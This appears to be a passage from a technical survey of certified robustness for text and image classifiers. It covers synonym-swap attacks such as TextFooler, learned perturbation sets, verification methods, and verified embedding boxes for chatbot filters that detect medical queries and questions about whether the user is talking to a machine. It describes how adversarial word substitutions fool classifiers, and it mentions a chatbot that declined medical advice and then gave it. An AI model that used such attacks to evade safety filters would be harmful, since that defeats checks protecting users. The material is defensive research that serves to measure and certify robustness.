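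People who chose the swaps themselves did worse. Mozes and colleagues asked crowd workers to fool the classifier by replacing individual words while preserving the meaning. Other readers judged that only 58% of the successful attempts kept the original sentiment. Swaps chosen by a person can therefore still change the sentiment, particularly if that person was trying to change the classifier's answer.

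### Swaps that go wrong together

Even if every entry on every list were acceptable by itself, some combinations would not be, because small shifts in meaning can add up. In one example that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "mildly entertaining" to "marginally comical". A "marginally entertaining" or "mildly comical" film might still be worth seeing, but a "marginally comical" film is barely funny.

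Readers also use nearby words to interpret a word, so two substitutions that each leave a phrase positive can make it negative when combined. In "a funny, clever film", someone might replace "funny" with "laughable", or "clever" with "cunning". "A laughable, clever film" and "a funny, cunning film" both still sound like praise, because the remaining original word shows how to read the new one. With both words replaced, "a laughable, cunning film" sounds like a complaint.

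A person who checks each swap in an otherwise unchanged sentence would miss both problems, and so does the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues, which checks swaps the same way. Even a limit of two swaps per sentence allows the last example.

Jia and colleagues ruled out drift from step to step for word swaps, but the same drift can affect checks on whole sentences. Hauser and colleagues found that the TextFooler program they used compared each new version of a text with the previous one. When they compared every version with the original instead and kept the thresholds unchanged, TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%.

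In the ratings that Mozes and colleagues collected, reviews tended to seem less natural the more words an attack had replaced, although the correlation was modest, at −0.31.

### Why the task matters

Whether an entry is wrong depends on the classifier's task. In AG News articles, TextFooler replaced "million" with "billion" and "Singapore" with "Malaysia". Both swaps change the facts, but an article about a prize or a medicine usually keeps its topic, so a topic classifier should give the same answer. A swap that seems milder can do more harm in sentiment classification. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) give the example of replacing "good" with "tolerable", and argue that only people can judge whether a text's label is still correct.

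Word substitutions are much more likely to change the correct label in entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The lists of Jia and colleagues allow "sometimes" to become "often", which rarely matters in a film review. But if the first sentence is "The journey is sometimes painful", an identical second sentence follows from it, and "The journey is often painful" does not.

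Replacing a word with a more general one can change the correct label in an entailment task. If both sentences describe the same scene with one person in it, "A woman is sleeping" contradicts "A man is sleeping". Changing "woman" to "person" turns the contradiction into an entailment, because "A person is sleeping" follows from "A man is sleeping". A list for entailment therefore needs words that imply each other. This is a stricter requirement than for sentiment, where the words only need to be about equally favourable.

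Jia and colleagues nevertheless used counter-fitted neighbours for both tasks. The human ratings above don't measure how often these neighbours change the correct answer in entailment. Morris and colleagues attacked classifiers on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, but collected human ratings only for reviews. The 85% from *Double Perturbation* is for sentiment and is probably far too high for entailment.

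### Auditing a list

An audit can remove entries that are wrong in almost any sentence, such as "quarry" for "career". Deleting an entry never invalidates an existing certificate, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every sentence in a set also gives that answer to every sentence in a subset. Deletion can also make new certificates possible, because the range of vectors for that word may shrink. Adding a missing synonym, however, requires recomputing every certificate for a text that contains the word.

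The cost of having people rate the synonym lists is manageable. Hauser and colleagues paid ten workers $2 each to rate 100 word pairs, which comes to 20 cents per pair. The lists of Jia and colleagues can contain roughly 205,000 entries, so rating them all at that rate would cost about $41,000.

Raters need clear instructions. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, surprisingly many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good" without changing the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation and test questions with known answers. Even with such measures, anyone auditing a list has to decide many close cases. When Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings per text, only about five agreed on the most common answer.

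Automatic checks can catch some of the errors in these lists, but they miss the most common kinds. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Cosine similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in another sense. Raising the similarity threshold therefore mainly removes errors that counter-fitting has already made rare.

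Sentence encoders, which turn whole sentences into vectors, did not solve the problem either. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, which attacks often use, replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity between the original and altered texts about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at detecting antonyms, but one of them, used in an existing attack, still could not reliably distinguish the right sense of a word from a wrong one. Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but the checker LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

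People who rate word pairs without seeing the sentence cannot judge whether a swap fits its context, however good their instructions are. In the ratings of Hauser and colleagues, WordNet swaps averaged 3.83 as isolated pairs and 2.70 in context. The two samples contained different pairs, so some of the difference may be chance, but an obvious explanation is that many words are synonyms in only one sense. "Lineage" can replace "blood" when it means ancestry, but not when it means a laboratory sample. For TextFooler's swaps the drop was smaller, from 3.88 to 3.47, and the share rated above 5 hardly changed.

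Rating swaps in context costs much more. Hauser and colleagues paid 50 cents for five such ratings of a swap. A film review with 10^31 variants might have 40 words with five alternatives each, since 6^40 is about 10^31, which makes 200 single swaps. At that rate, checking one such review would cost $100 and checking 1,000 would cost $100,000. The ratings for one review also couldn't be reused for the next.

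An easier approach is to let a program choose the sense of each word and use a separate list for each sense. Chiang and Lee recommend this for attacks that use WordNet. A certified system could do the same, because each position would still have a fixed list that does not depend on the other swaps, and interval bounds require nothing more. A person could still inspect the lists, but the perturbation set for a sentence would depend on the program's choice of sense, and an error could include the wrong list or leave out the right one.

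Separate lists for each sense would still allow "a laughable, cunning film". Excluding this combination while keeping both single swaps requires a rule that links the two positions. Interval bounds over separate lists cannot use such a rule, so they would still cover the excluded combination, and the classifier would have to label it favourable to obtain a certificate.

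## Perturbation sets learned from pairs of examples

Nobody can write down every restriction like the one that would allow "laughable" and "cunning" separately but not together. A generator that produces the whole altered text at once could in principle learn such restrictions from examples. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed using a learned generator to define the perturbation set when no formula describes the allowed changes. Their method needs only pairs of an original example and an altered version. They tested it on images, with changes such as fog, blur and different lighting.

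### A ball of latent codes

The generator g takes the original x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code. The perturbation set contains everything that g produces from codes up to a certain size:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Each code stands for one way of altering x. If x is a street photograph, one code might add fog and another might blur the picture. The norm ‖z‖ is the code's distance from zero, so the allowed codes fill a ball of radius ε.

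Wong and Kolter trained the generator as part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks. For an original x and its altered version v, they work as follows:

1. The encoder sees both x and v. It outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution of codes that describe the change from x to v.
2. The prior network sees only x. It outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution of codes for plausible changes to x.
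3. The decoder, which is g, receives x and a code from the encoder's distribution and tries to reproduce v.

Training minimises the squared error between v and the decoder's output plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. Without the KL term, the encoder could place the codes for different v so far apart that no ball of moderate size would contain them all. After training, the perturbation set depends only on the prior network and the decoder. The ball has the same centre as the prior network's distribution, and its radius ε is measured in units of that distribution's spread, so the same ε can be used for every x.

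To choose ε, Wong and Kolter take held-out pairs, measure how far the encoder places each one from the prior's centre, and use the largest distance. A single unusual pair can therefore enlarge the set for every input. They argue that a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, because the smaller set might leave out real attacks. This argument makes sense for testing a classifier, but for a certificate every extra member is another input that must receive the original label.

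### What the theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. A set has the "necessary subset" property for a pair (x, v) if some member of S(x) lies within a stated error of v. It has the "sufficient likelihood" property if codes drawn at random from the ball give v at least a stated likelihood. Certification requires the necessary subset property, because otherwise the certificate does not cover real alterations. Sufficient likelihood matters more for generating extra training data.

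They prove one theorem about each property. For the necessary subset property, suppose that codes from the encoder's distribution reproduce v with an average squared error of at most E, and that the KL divergence in dimension i is at most K_i/2. Choose any share s between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that contains this share of a standard normal distribution. Then some member of S(x) has a squared error of at most E/s, provided that the set's radius is at least

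ε = B · r + √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K_k),

where k is the number of dimensions and B limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior's.

In the proof, with s = ½, half of the encoder's codes lie within r of its centre. If all of these had an error above 2E, the average error would exceed E, so at least one has an error of 2E or less. The KL terms then limit how far this code can lie from the centre of the prior. With ideal training, E and the K_i go to zero, so the error vanishes and ε shrinks to r. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never reach this limit.

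The theorem on sufficient likelihood bounds the average error over random codes in the ball. Its bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the K_i and r.

Both theorems assume low training losses for the pair. Anyone can measure these losses on held-out pairs, but the theorems don't cover kinds of alteration missing from the pairs. They also don't limit what else S(x) contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the average error is below 0.01 but the maximum is 100. They add that the set can rightly contain distant members, since a digit tilted left is far from the same digit tilted right and both belong in the set.

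They estimated how far S(x) strays by searching it for the members closest to and farthest from each recorded alteration. The errors are comparable only within a row:

| Images | Alterations | Closest member | Average member | Farthest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotation, scaling, shifting | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 12 kinds of corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
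| Photographed scenes | 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

For both kinds of photographs, the closest member has a small error, and the farthest member's error is more than 20 times larger. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone whether the farthest members are plausible, and Wong and Kolter also rely on printed samples.

Good pairs were easy to get for these images, because a program can apply 12 kinds of corruption to each of 50,000 photographs, and a camera on a tripod can record one scene under many lights. On the digits, a set trained on a single altered copy of each digit matched the closest-member error of a set trained on unlimited copies.

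### A certificate for the vote

Wong and Kolter certify with randomized smoothing, applied to the codes instead of the pixels. Their system draws 10,000 random codes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, generates an image from each, and has a classifier vote on the results. The radius formula from CISS then applies to shifts of the codes. For a winning share of at least p, with p above one half, it simplifies to

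R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The chance of wrongly certifying an image is 0.1%. Even 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 3.2σ, so larger radii need more noise.

On CIFAR-10, they tested radii of 2.7 and 3.9, which contain the codes of 25% and 50% of the corruptions:

| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered images (%) | Certified at 2.7 (%) | Certified at 3.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
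| 1.22 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 15.3 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 |

The figure of 86.7% at radius 2.7 should be read with caution, because it would mean that the system certified every image it classified correctly. No image received a certificate at radius 10.2, which contains 75% of the corruptions, and the full set has a radius of 28. A classifier trained against attacks in the latent space labelled 55.6% of images correctly when attacked at radius 10.2, but without a guarantee.

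The task for the lighting changes was to label every pixel with its material. The smoothed system labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary changes of lighting and certified 12.4% at a radius that contains half of those changes.

As with SAFER, the certificate applies to the vote and not to the underlying classifier. Unlike in ordinary smoothing, it also doesn't by itself prove that the deployed system gives x and every member of S(x) the same label. The proof shifts the codes while x stays fixed, but a deployed system receives only the altered image v, so its vote uses images generated from v instead of x. With noise added directly to pixels, this makes no difference, because adding noise to an altered image is the same as shifting the noise around the original. With a learned generator, the deployed vote is sure to match the one in the proof only if altering an image twice has the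 same effect as altering it once with the two codes added together. A generator that rotates images comes close to this, but one trained to add fog to clear photographs may do something quite different to a foggy one.

### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) avoid both the vote and this limitation in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They feed the output of a generator g like Wong and Kolter's directly into an ordinary classifier f and treat the two as one network. For a fixed x, the only remaining input is the code z, so the task is to prove that f(g(z, x)) gives the right label for every z in the ball. The proof is deterministic and applies to f itself on every image generated from the ball.

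The main difficulty is the generator's last layer, which applies an S-shaped function called a sigmoid to each output value. A digit image has 784 of these values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The method encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines, then searches for a code that would give the wrong label under this approximation. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the method checks the code it found against the real sigmoids. If the label is still wrong, the search ends. If not, the method tightens the bound by adding a bend at that point and tries again.

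For one pair of networks on digits with a shear (a sideways slant), this raised the average provable radius from 0.104 to 0.157. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method could certify within 20 minutes each:

| Images and alteration | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
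| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are much smaller than Wong and Kolter's, but the numbers are not directly comparable because each generator has its own scale. The radii are also small relative to the generator's own prior. A ball of radius 0.1 contains at most 8% of the codes drawn from the prior, and less if the code has more than one dimension.

When a proof fails, the method may return an image that the classifier gets wrong. A person can judge from it whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, much as with the failures that exhaustive checking finds in word lists. But a successful proof returns no image to inspect, even if the set contains pictures that deserve another label. Wu and colleagues name the quality of the generator and the small size of the classifiers they can verify as main limitations. They recommend that people check the generated alterations, and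 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this recommendation.

Later work has continued to use images. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the latent space of an autoencoder trained on pictures from a car's front camera.

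### When x is a sentence

The definition of S(x) also makes sense for text. Trained on pairs of sentences and their paraphrases, g could take a code and the sentence "A funny film, and I highly recommend it" and output "Go and see it, it's hilarious", which no list of word swaps can produce. But several things that work for images don't work for text.

A small change in the code changes a decoded image slightly, but a text decoder writes either the same words or different ones. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder that reproduces up to 97.4% of documents word for word. They added random noise to its codes and compared the decoded text with the text decoded without noise. In one version, the similarity was 0.999 with noise of size 1, 0.853 with noise of size 1.5 and 0.263 with noise of size 2. A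 ball within the stable range would contain almost nothing but the original text, so a certificate for it would be easy to get and nearly worthless. The stable range may also be smaller than it appears here, because a certificate has to cover the worst direction and the test used random ones.

Beyond the stable range, the meaning of the text can change. When Pathak and colleagues decoded the midpoint between the codes of two texts, the result was usually readable but not an average of the two meanings. It often kept the sentence structure but changed the people, actions or reasons.

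Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, had seen similar jumps in an early variational autoencoder for sentences. Sentences decoded along a line between two codes went directly from "i want to be with you" to "i do n't want to be with you". The codes mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech. The centre of the code distribution for "how are you doing?" decoded to "what are you doing?".

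*Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) shows that an autoencoder can give similar sentences distant codes, although training on slightly corrupted inputs reduces this. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) reports that abrupt breaks are common throughout the latent spaces of text autoencoders. These autoencoders learned to reproduce single texts. Training on good paraphrase pairs should bring sentences with the same meaning closer together, but it may not make the latent space smooth.

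A text decoder can also ignore the code. It can predict each word quite well from the previous ones, so training may drive the KL term to zero and leave no information in the code. Bowman and colleagues saw this in most of their training runs until they phased in the KL term and hid some of the previous words from the decoder. A paraphrase generator with this fault would write the same sentence for every code, so S(x) would have only one member.

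### Closeness without squared error

The theorem on the necessary subset property measures closeness by squared error, which suits pixels but not words. If a writer drops the first word of a sentence, every later word moves one place, so a position-by-position comparison gives a large error even though the meaning may be the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" can produce a small error, because the two words' vectors are often close.

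Part of the theorem still holds if another loss replaces squared error, because the argument about averages works for any nonnegative loss and the formula for ε depends only on the codes. The usual training loss for a text decoder is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the exact wording of v. If this loss averages E over the encoder's codes, some code in the ball has a loss of at most E/s.

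If p is above one half, every word of v has a probability above one half when its turn comes, so a decoder that always picks the most probable word will write v exactly from this code. Guaranteeing this with s = ½ requires E to be below about 0.35. By comparison, the autoencoder of Bowman and colleagues had an average reconstruction loss of 99 per sentence on a standard collection of news text. Pathak and colleagues achieved near-exact copying, which suggests that low losses are possible today, but their decoder reproduces the text it was given, and its code consists of 256 vectors.

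A low loss per word doesn't ensure that a model reproduces whole documents exactly. When Pathak and colleagues increased the number of trainable parameters in one model, the loss on new documents fell from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of documents reproduced exactly also fell, from 30.6% to 0.4%. The loss is calculated for each word assuming all earlier words are right, but in use, one wrong word affects everything after it.

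The necessary subset property loses much of its value when the learned set doesn't reproduce paraphrases exactly. An image with a small squared error usually still shows the same thing, but changing one word in a paraphrase can change its meaning, as when "highly" becomes "hardly". Under the theorem, the real paraphrase would count as nearly covered, even though the certificate would apply only to the sentence with the wrong word.

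The theorems also don't rule out such a sentence being in the set alongside the correct paraphrase. The narrow spike in Wong and Kolter's example could be a small region of codes where the decoder inserts a "not". This region would hardly affect the average training loss, but a certificate for the whole ball would require the classifier to give the same label with or without the "not".

### Bounding a decoder that writes word by word

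An image decoder computes all pixels in one pass, so one can propagate intervals through it as through any other network. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) includes such a calculation for a small digit decoder and a box of latent codes.

A typical text decoder instead chooses a word, feeds it back in and computes the next one. Suppose that over a box of codes, the score for "funny" as the next word lies between 2.0 and 3.0, and the score for "amusing" between 1.5 and 2.4. Because the ranges overlap, either word might be chosen, and the analysis has to allow for both. Following each possibility separately soon takes too much computation, since two options at each of 20 positions give about a million sentences. The alternative is to merge the two words into one box. The next scores then have wider ranges, more words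 overlap, and the box soon contains sentences that no code produces. The end-of-sentence marker can also be among the overlapping options, which makes the length of the text uncertain too.

A decoder that doesn't take its own earlier words as input avoids this feedback. Bowman and colleagues tried one, but it produced phrases like "i i hear some of of of". Newer methods that generate all words at once do better, although Pathak and colleagues say they are often still less fluent than word-by-word models.

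In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say that existing neural network verifiers cannot handle this combination of random choice, step-by-step generation and decoding rules. Their method explores a language model's possible answers to a prompt, starting with the most probable. At any point, the total probability of the answers known to be acceptable is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable answer, and adding the unexplored probability gives an upper bound. But the method works for one fixed prompt, where each possible next word has a definite probability. Over a ball of codes, each of those probabilities would be a range.

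### Generators of text variants

The closest work on text uses latent spaces to search for errors. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) starts from a sentence's latent code, draws random codes at increasing distances from it, and decodes them until a classifier changes its answer. This shows that the classifier can fail at that distance from the original, but like any attack, the search can't prove that the classifier is robust at smaller distances.

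Their examples also show that such a neighbourhood can contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. One task was to judge "The man is walking his dog" against a sentence about a man grilling. The variants that changed a classifier's answer included "A man is winning a race" as well as the close paraphrase "The person is walking a dog".

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) generates new texts of a chosen class from random codes, so it doesn't define a set of rewordings of one input. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) comes closer to Wong and Kolter's definition because it adds Gaussian noise to the code of a given sentence. It then uses the classifier's probabilities to adjust the noise until the decoded sentences fool the classifier.

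*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains language models against "continuous paraphrases", which are changes to the model's internal values. The method makes these changes as large as possible while limiting how much they raise the model's prediction loss, assuming that a real paraphrase would not raise it much. Because the changes never become text, nobody can read them to check whether they preserve the original meaning.

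None of these works gives a certificate for text, and there appears to be no published certificate over the latent ball of a text generator. One based on smoothing should be feasible. Smoothing needs only the final labels, so the decoder's jumps and feedback would not matter, and the formula for R would apply unchanged. It would take a lot of computation, since Wong and Kolter's settings would require generating 10,000 texts for every input. It would also have the same limitation as their image certificates. It would guarantee a stable vote over paraphrases of the original review, but the system might receive only the reworded review and vote over paraphrases of that.

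## Paraphrases enclosed in boxes of sentence vectors

Any certificate over a ball of latent codes has to account for the decoder that turns the codes into text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, avoid this because their method never turns vectors back into text. They use a generator only to write a few examples, turn the examples into vectors, draw a box around the vectors, and try to prove that a classifier gives every vector in the box the same label.

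They intend their classifiers as filters in front of a chatbot. One filter recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, because new laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about this. It uses the R-U-A-Robot collection of 6,800 questions and remarks. Half of these, counting 680 ambiguous ones, call for the chatbot to identify itself, as "Am I speaking with a person?" does. The other filter recognises medical queries, so that the chatbot can decline to give advice. It uses 2,917 queries from Reddit, 1,417 of them medical. Only robot questions and medical queries get boxes, since missing one of these is worse than a false alarm.

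A separate filter seems worthwhile, because instructing a chatbot did not work well. When Casadio and colleagues told the chatbot Vicuna-13b to give a fixed reply to every medical query, it caught about 70% of them. Some of its replies declined to give medical advice and then gave it.

### From a question to a verified box

The method has five steps:

1. A program makes variants of each question. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a ronot?") and others have edited words ("Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?"). For medical queries, Polyjuice, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, also rewrites the whole sentence. In later experiments, Vicuna rephrases each question five times instead.
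2. A sentence encoder turns the question and each variant into a vector. The classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. The method rotates the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. It then records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and these limits define the box.
4. During training, a search moves through the box towards points where the classifier's loss is higher, and the classifier learns to label those points correctly.
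5. A verifier tries to prove that the trained classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

Rotation helps most when the vectors lie roughly along a slanted line. Suppose a question and two variants have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1.2). With the original axes, the smallest box around them is a square with an area of 4. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, the box is about 2.83 long and 0.14 wide, so its area is 0.4.

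The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and about 4,200 parameters. It is small enough for a complete verifier, which, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a point that violates it. Marabou is a complete verifier that can split each ReLU into two cases, active and inactive. Once a case is chosen for every ReLU, the network is linear, and linear programming gives an exact answer. There are 2^128 possible combinations, but bounds on the units' inputs usually rule out most of them.

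The encoder has 22 million parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the classifier, and the proof does not cover it. This is sound, because the certificate concerns vectors. If E(s) is the encoder's vector for a sentence s, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { s : E(s) lies in the box for x }.

Anyone can test whether a sentence belongs to this set by encoding it and comparing 30 numbers with their limits. But there is no way to list the members, because the encoder does not turn vectors back into sentences and most points in the box are not the vector of any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap, a term they also use when the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. A person can therefore audit a box only by thinking of sentences to try, rather than by reading every entry as with a word list.

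### Why the empty space matters

A box around one question and six word-edited versions of it contains seven known vectors. In 30 dimensions, the box has 2^30 corners, more than a billion, and almost all of its volume is empty. Casadio and colleagues consider the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the points, ideal, but they use boxes because constructing a hull takes too long in so many dimensions. However, seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and the vector of a new sentence would almost never fall inside it. A box can include new sentences only because of its empty space.

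The certificate adds nothing for the seven sentences, because running the classifier on each of them gives an exact answer, as with the exhaustive checks of short synonym lists. It is useful only if the box also contains other rewordings of the question. If the box contains sentences that should have a different label, the certificate is misleading.

Casadio and colleagues therefore report three measures. Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the share of generated test variants whose vectors fall inside at least one box, so it estimates coverage. Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain the vector of a sentence from the other class.

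They compared their boxes with cubes centred on each question's vector, which require no variants. They also tried a single large box around all the robot questions or medical queries in the training data, and shrank it until it excluded every other training sentence. The table gives the highest verifiability that any of their networks reached. They used the verifier ERAN, which is faster but less exact than Marabou, for the narrowest cubes and the single large box, and Marabou for the rest.

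| Data | Region | Verified (%) | Test variants inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Cubes of width 0.01 | 99.60 | 0.09 |
| Medical | Cubes of width 0.1 | 62.57 | 28.49 |
| Medical | Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | 82.24 | 28.74 |
| Medical | One large box | 0 | 37.13 |
| Robot | Cubes of width 0.01 | 98.22 | 1.95 |
| Robot | Cubes of width 0.1 | 18.46 | 38.47 |
| Robot | Boxes from word edits | 45.12 | 47.67 |
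| Robot | One large box | 0 | 50.91 |

The narrowest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, because they contain only 10 of the 11,209 medical test variants. They would look like the best choice in a study that reported only verifiability.

On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes contain only 28 more test variants than the wider cubes, although their average volume is 200 times as large, but Marabou can verify more of them. Marabou verified 82.24% of the Polyjuice boxes, and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41%. Both verifiers can be complete, so the difference probably comes from boxes on which Marabou ran out of time. ERAN, which relies on linear bounds, verified only 57.36%. On the robot data, the boxes from word edits do better than the wider cubes on both coverage and verifiability, but fewer than half of them are verified.

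The figures for test variants include those in boxes that failed verification. If the variants were spread evenly over the boxes, about 24% of the medical variants (0.8224 × 28.74%) and 22% of the robot variants would fall inside a verified box. The same calculation gives 18% and 7% for the wider cubes. The true shares are probably lower, because small boxes are easier to verify and contain fewer variants.

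Coverage is low partly because a new variant has to stay within the box's limits in all 30 dimensions. Even if it had an independent 96% chance of doing so in each dimension, it would land in the box only 29% of the time.

These percentages are also weak evidence about paraphrases. Most of the test variants contain typing errors or word edits, and only the medical set includes any Polyjuice rewrites. Some of the test variants were also made with the same kinds of edit as the sentences that define the boxes. Putting a verb into the past tense often has only one possible result, so some test variants are probably identical to those sentences. Casadio and colleagues did not test how many rewordings written by people fall inside the boxes.

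Compared with ordinary training, training against the worst points in the boxes raised the share that Marabou verified from 61.57% to 82.24% for the Polyjuice boxes and from 11.69% to 45.12% for the boxes from word edits. It lowered accuracy on test questions by only about one point. Simply adding the variants to the training data lowered the Polyjuice figure from 61.57% to 38.22% and left the word-edit figure almost unchanged at 11.30%. A network can learn to label every variant correctly and still misclassify points between them.

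### Larger boxes from Vicuna

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna, whose rewrites are more varied. For each question, they drew a single box around the typing errors, word edits and Vicuna paraphrases. On the robot data, this increased the average box volume from about 10^−30 to about 10^−19. In 30 dimensions, that means sides of about 0.24 instead of 0.10.

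With training against the new boxes, Marabou verified 15.92% of the robot boxes and 70.61% of the medical ones, down from 45.12% and 82.24%. More varied paraphrases better represent what people might write, but they also lie farther apart, which makes the box larger and harder to verify. The drop is larger for the robot data, perhaps because its other class includes many similar-looking questions, such as "Are you a liar".

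Training against these boxes made the robot filter more robust in practice, including where no proof succeeded. It caught 94.7% of the altered robot questions in the test data, up from 71.9%. But its precision on unaltered questions, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. Some of the boxes probably extend into regions occupied by other questions, which the classifier then learns to label as robot questions. False alarms do little harm for this filter, because they only make the chatbot say that it is a machine when nobody asked.

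Larger encoders did not help. With two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified at most 11.63% of the robot boxes and 24.92% of the medical ones. The robot filter's precision fell to about 60% with the larger encoder.

The generalisability of the medical boxes is 70.05%, much higher than in the first experiments, even though the figure now counts only verified boxes. But the test variants appear to be the ones that define the boxes, since the totals match exactly, at 15,530 for the medical data and 44,013 for the robot data. Each of these variants lies in its own box by construction, so if 70.61% of the boxes are verified, about 70% of the variants must lie in verified boxes. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about unseen rewordings.

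### What two readers thought of the variants

Casadio and colleagues had two annotators compare a sample of 290 variants with their originals, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. Each set included 50 Vicuna paraphrases, and the rest were typing errors and word edits. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3, and decided whether the original label was still correct. The table gives both annotators' decisions about the labels.

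| Variants | Label wrong (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, typing errors and word edits | 0.9 and 4.5 | 10.9 and 10.0 |
| Robot, Vicuna paraphrases | 20 and 24 | 2 and 6 |
| Medical, typing errors and word edits | 0 and 0 | 10.0 and 2.5 |
| Medical, Vicuna paraphrases | 4 and 0 | 8 and 26 |

On the robot data, Vicuna's paraphrases lost the correct label far more often than the simpler edits did. One annotator judged that 10 of the 50 paraphrases had lost it, and the other judged that 12 had. With so few examples, the true share by the first annotator's judgement could be anywhere from about 11% to 33% from sampling error alone. The annotators also often disagreed about which variants were wrong. Their agreement on labels was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for grammar, where only one of them counted typing errors as mistakes. Agreement on meaning was moderate.

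The simpler edits repeat a word, swap two letters or change a tense. None of them replaces a word with a synonym, so the comparison does not test synonym lists. Casadio and colleagues left synonyms out because they expected the paraphrases to cover them. The simpler edits also keep the label easily, since a misspelt question about robots is still obviously a question about robots. Vicuna dates from 2023, and newer models may paraphrase more faithfully.

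Vicuna changed the meaning about as often on the medical data as on the robot data. The annotators gave one of the two lowest scores for meaning to 26% and 30% of the medical paraphrases, and to 26% and 24% of the robot paraphrases. But a medical query whose meaning has changed is usually still a medical query. Casadio and colleagues give "How many years will I be contagious?" as a variant of "How long will I be contagious?". The new question implies a much longer illness, but a chatbot should decline to answer either one.

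The best verification results depend on the Polyjuice rewrites, which nobody rated. Polyjuice generates counterfactuals, which are sentences altered to test how a model responds when the content changes, so its rewrites are not necessarily paraphrases. This does limited harm in the medical filter, where a rewritten query probably keeps its label, but a box around counterfactual versions of a film review could easily contain both praise and criticism.

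### Wrong sentences in verified boxes

To measure embedding error, Casadio and colleagues made variants of the sentences in the other class and checked whether any fell inside a verified box. None of the 12,709 medical variants did. With training against the Vicuna boxes, 72 of the 40,270 robot variants fell inside a verified box, all in the same one. Across all their tests, at most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes contained such a variant.

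One of the sentences found inside a box was "You a liar", a variant of "Are you a liar". Some of these cases may come from faults in the data. The R-U-A-Robot collection assigns "are robot you you a" to the other class because it is ungrammatical, but scrambling the words of a real robot question can produce almost the same string.

The error rate is below 0.1% when measured over all boxes, but only verified boxes can count as errors. In the worst case, 3 of about 744 verified boxes (0.4%) contained a wrong sentence, which is still low.

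A more serious problem is that the measure includes only variants of sentences from the other class. If Vicuna turns a robot question into something else, the result lies inside the question's box by construction but doesn't count as an error. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human.

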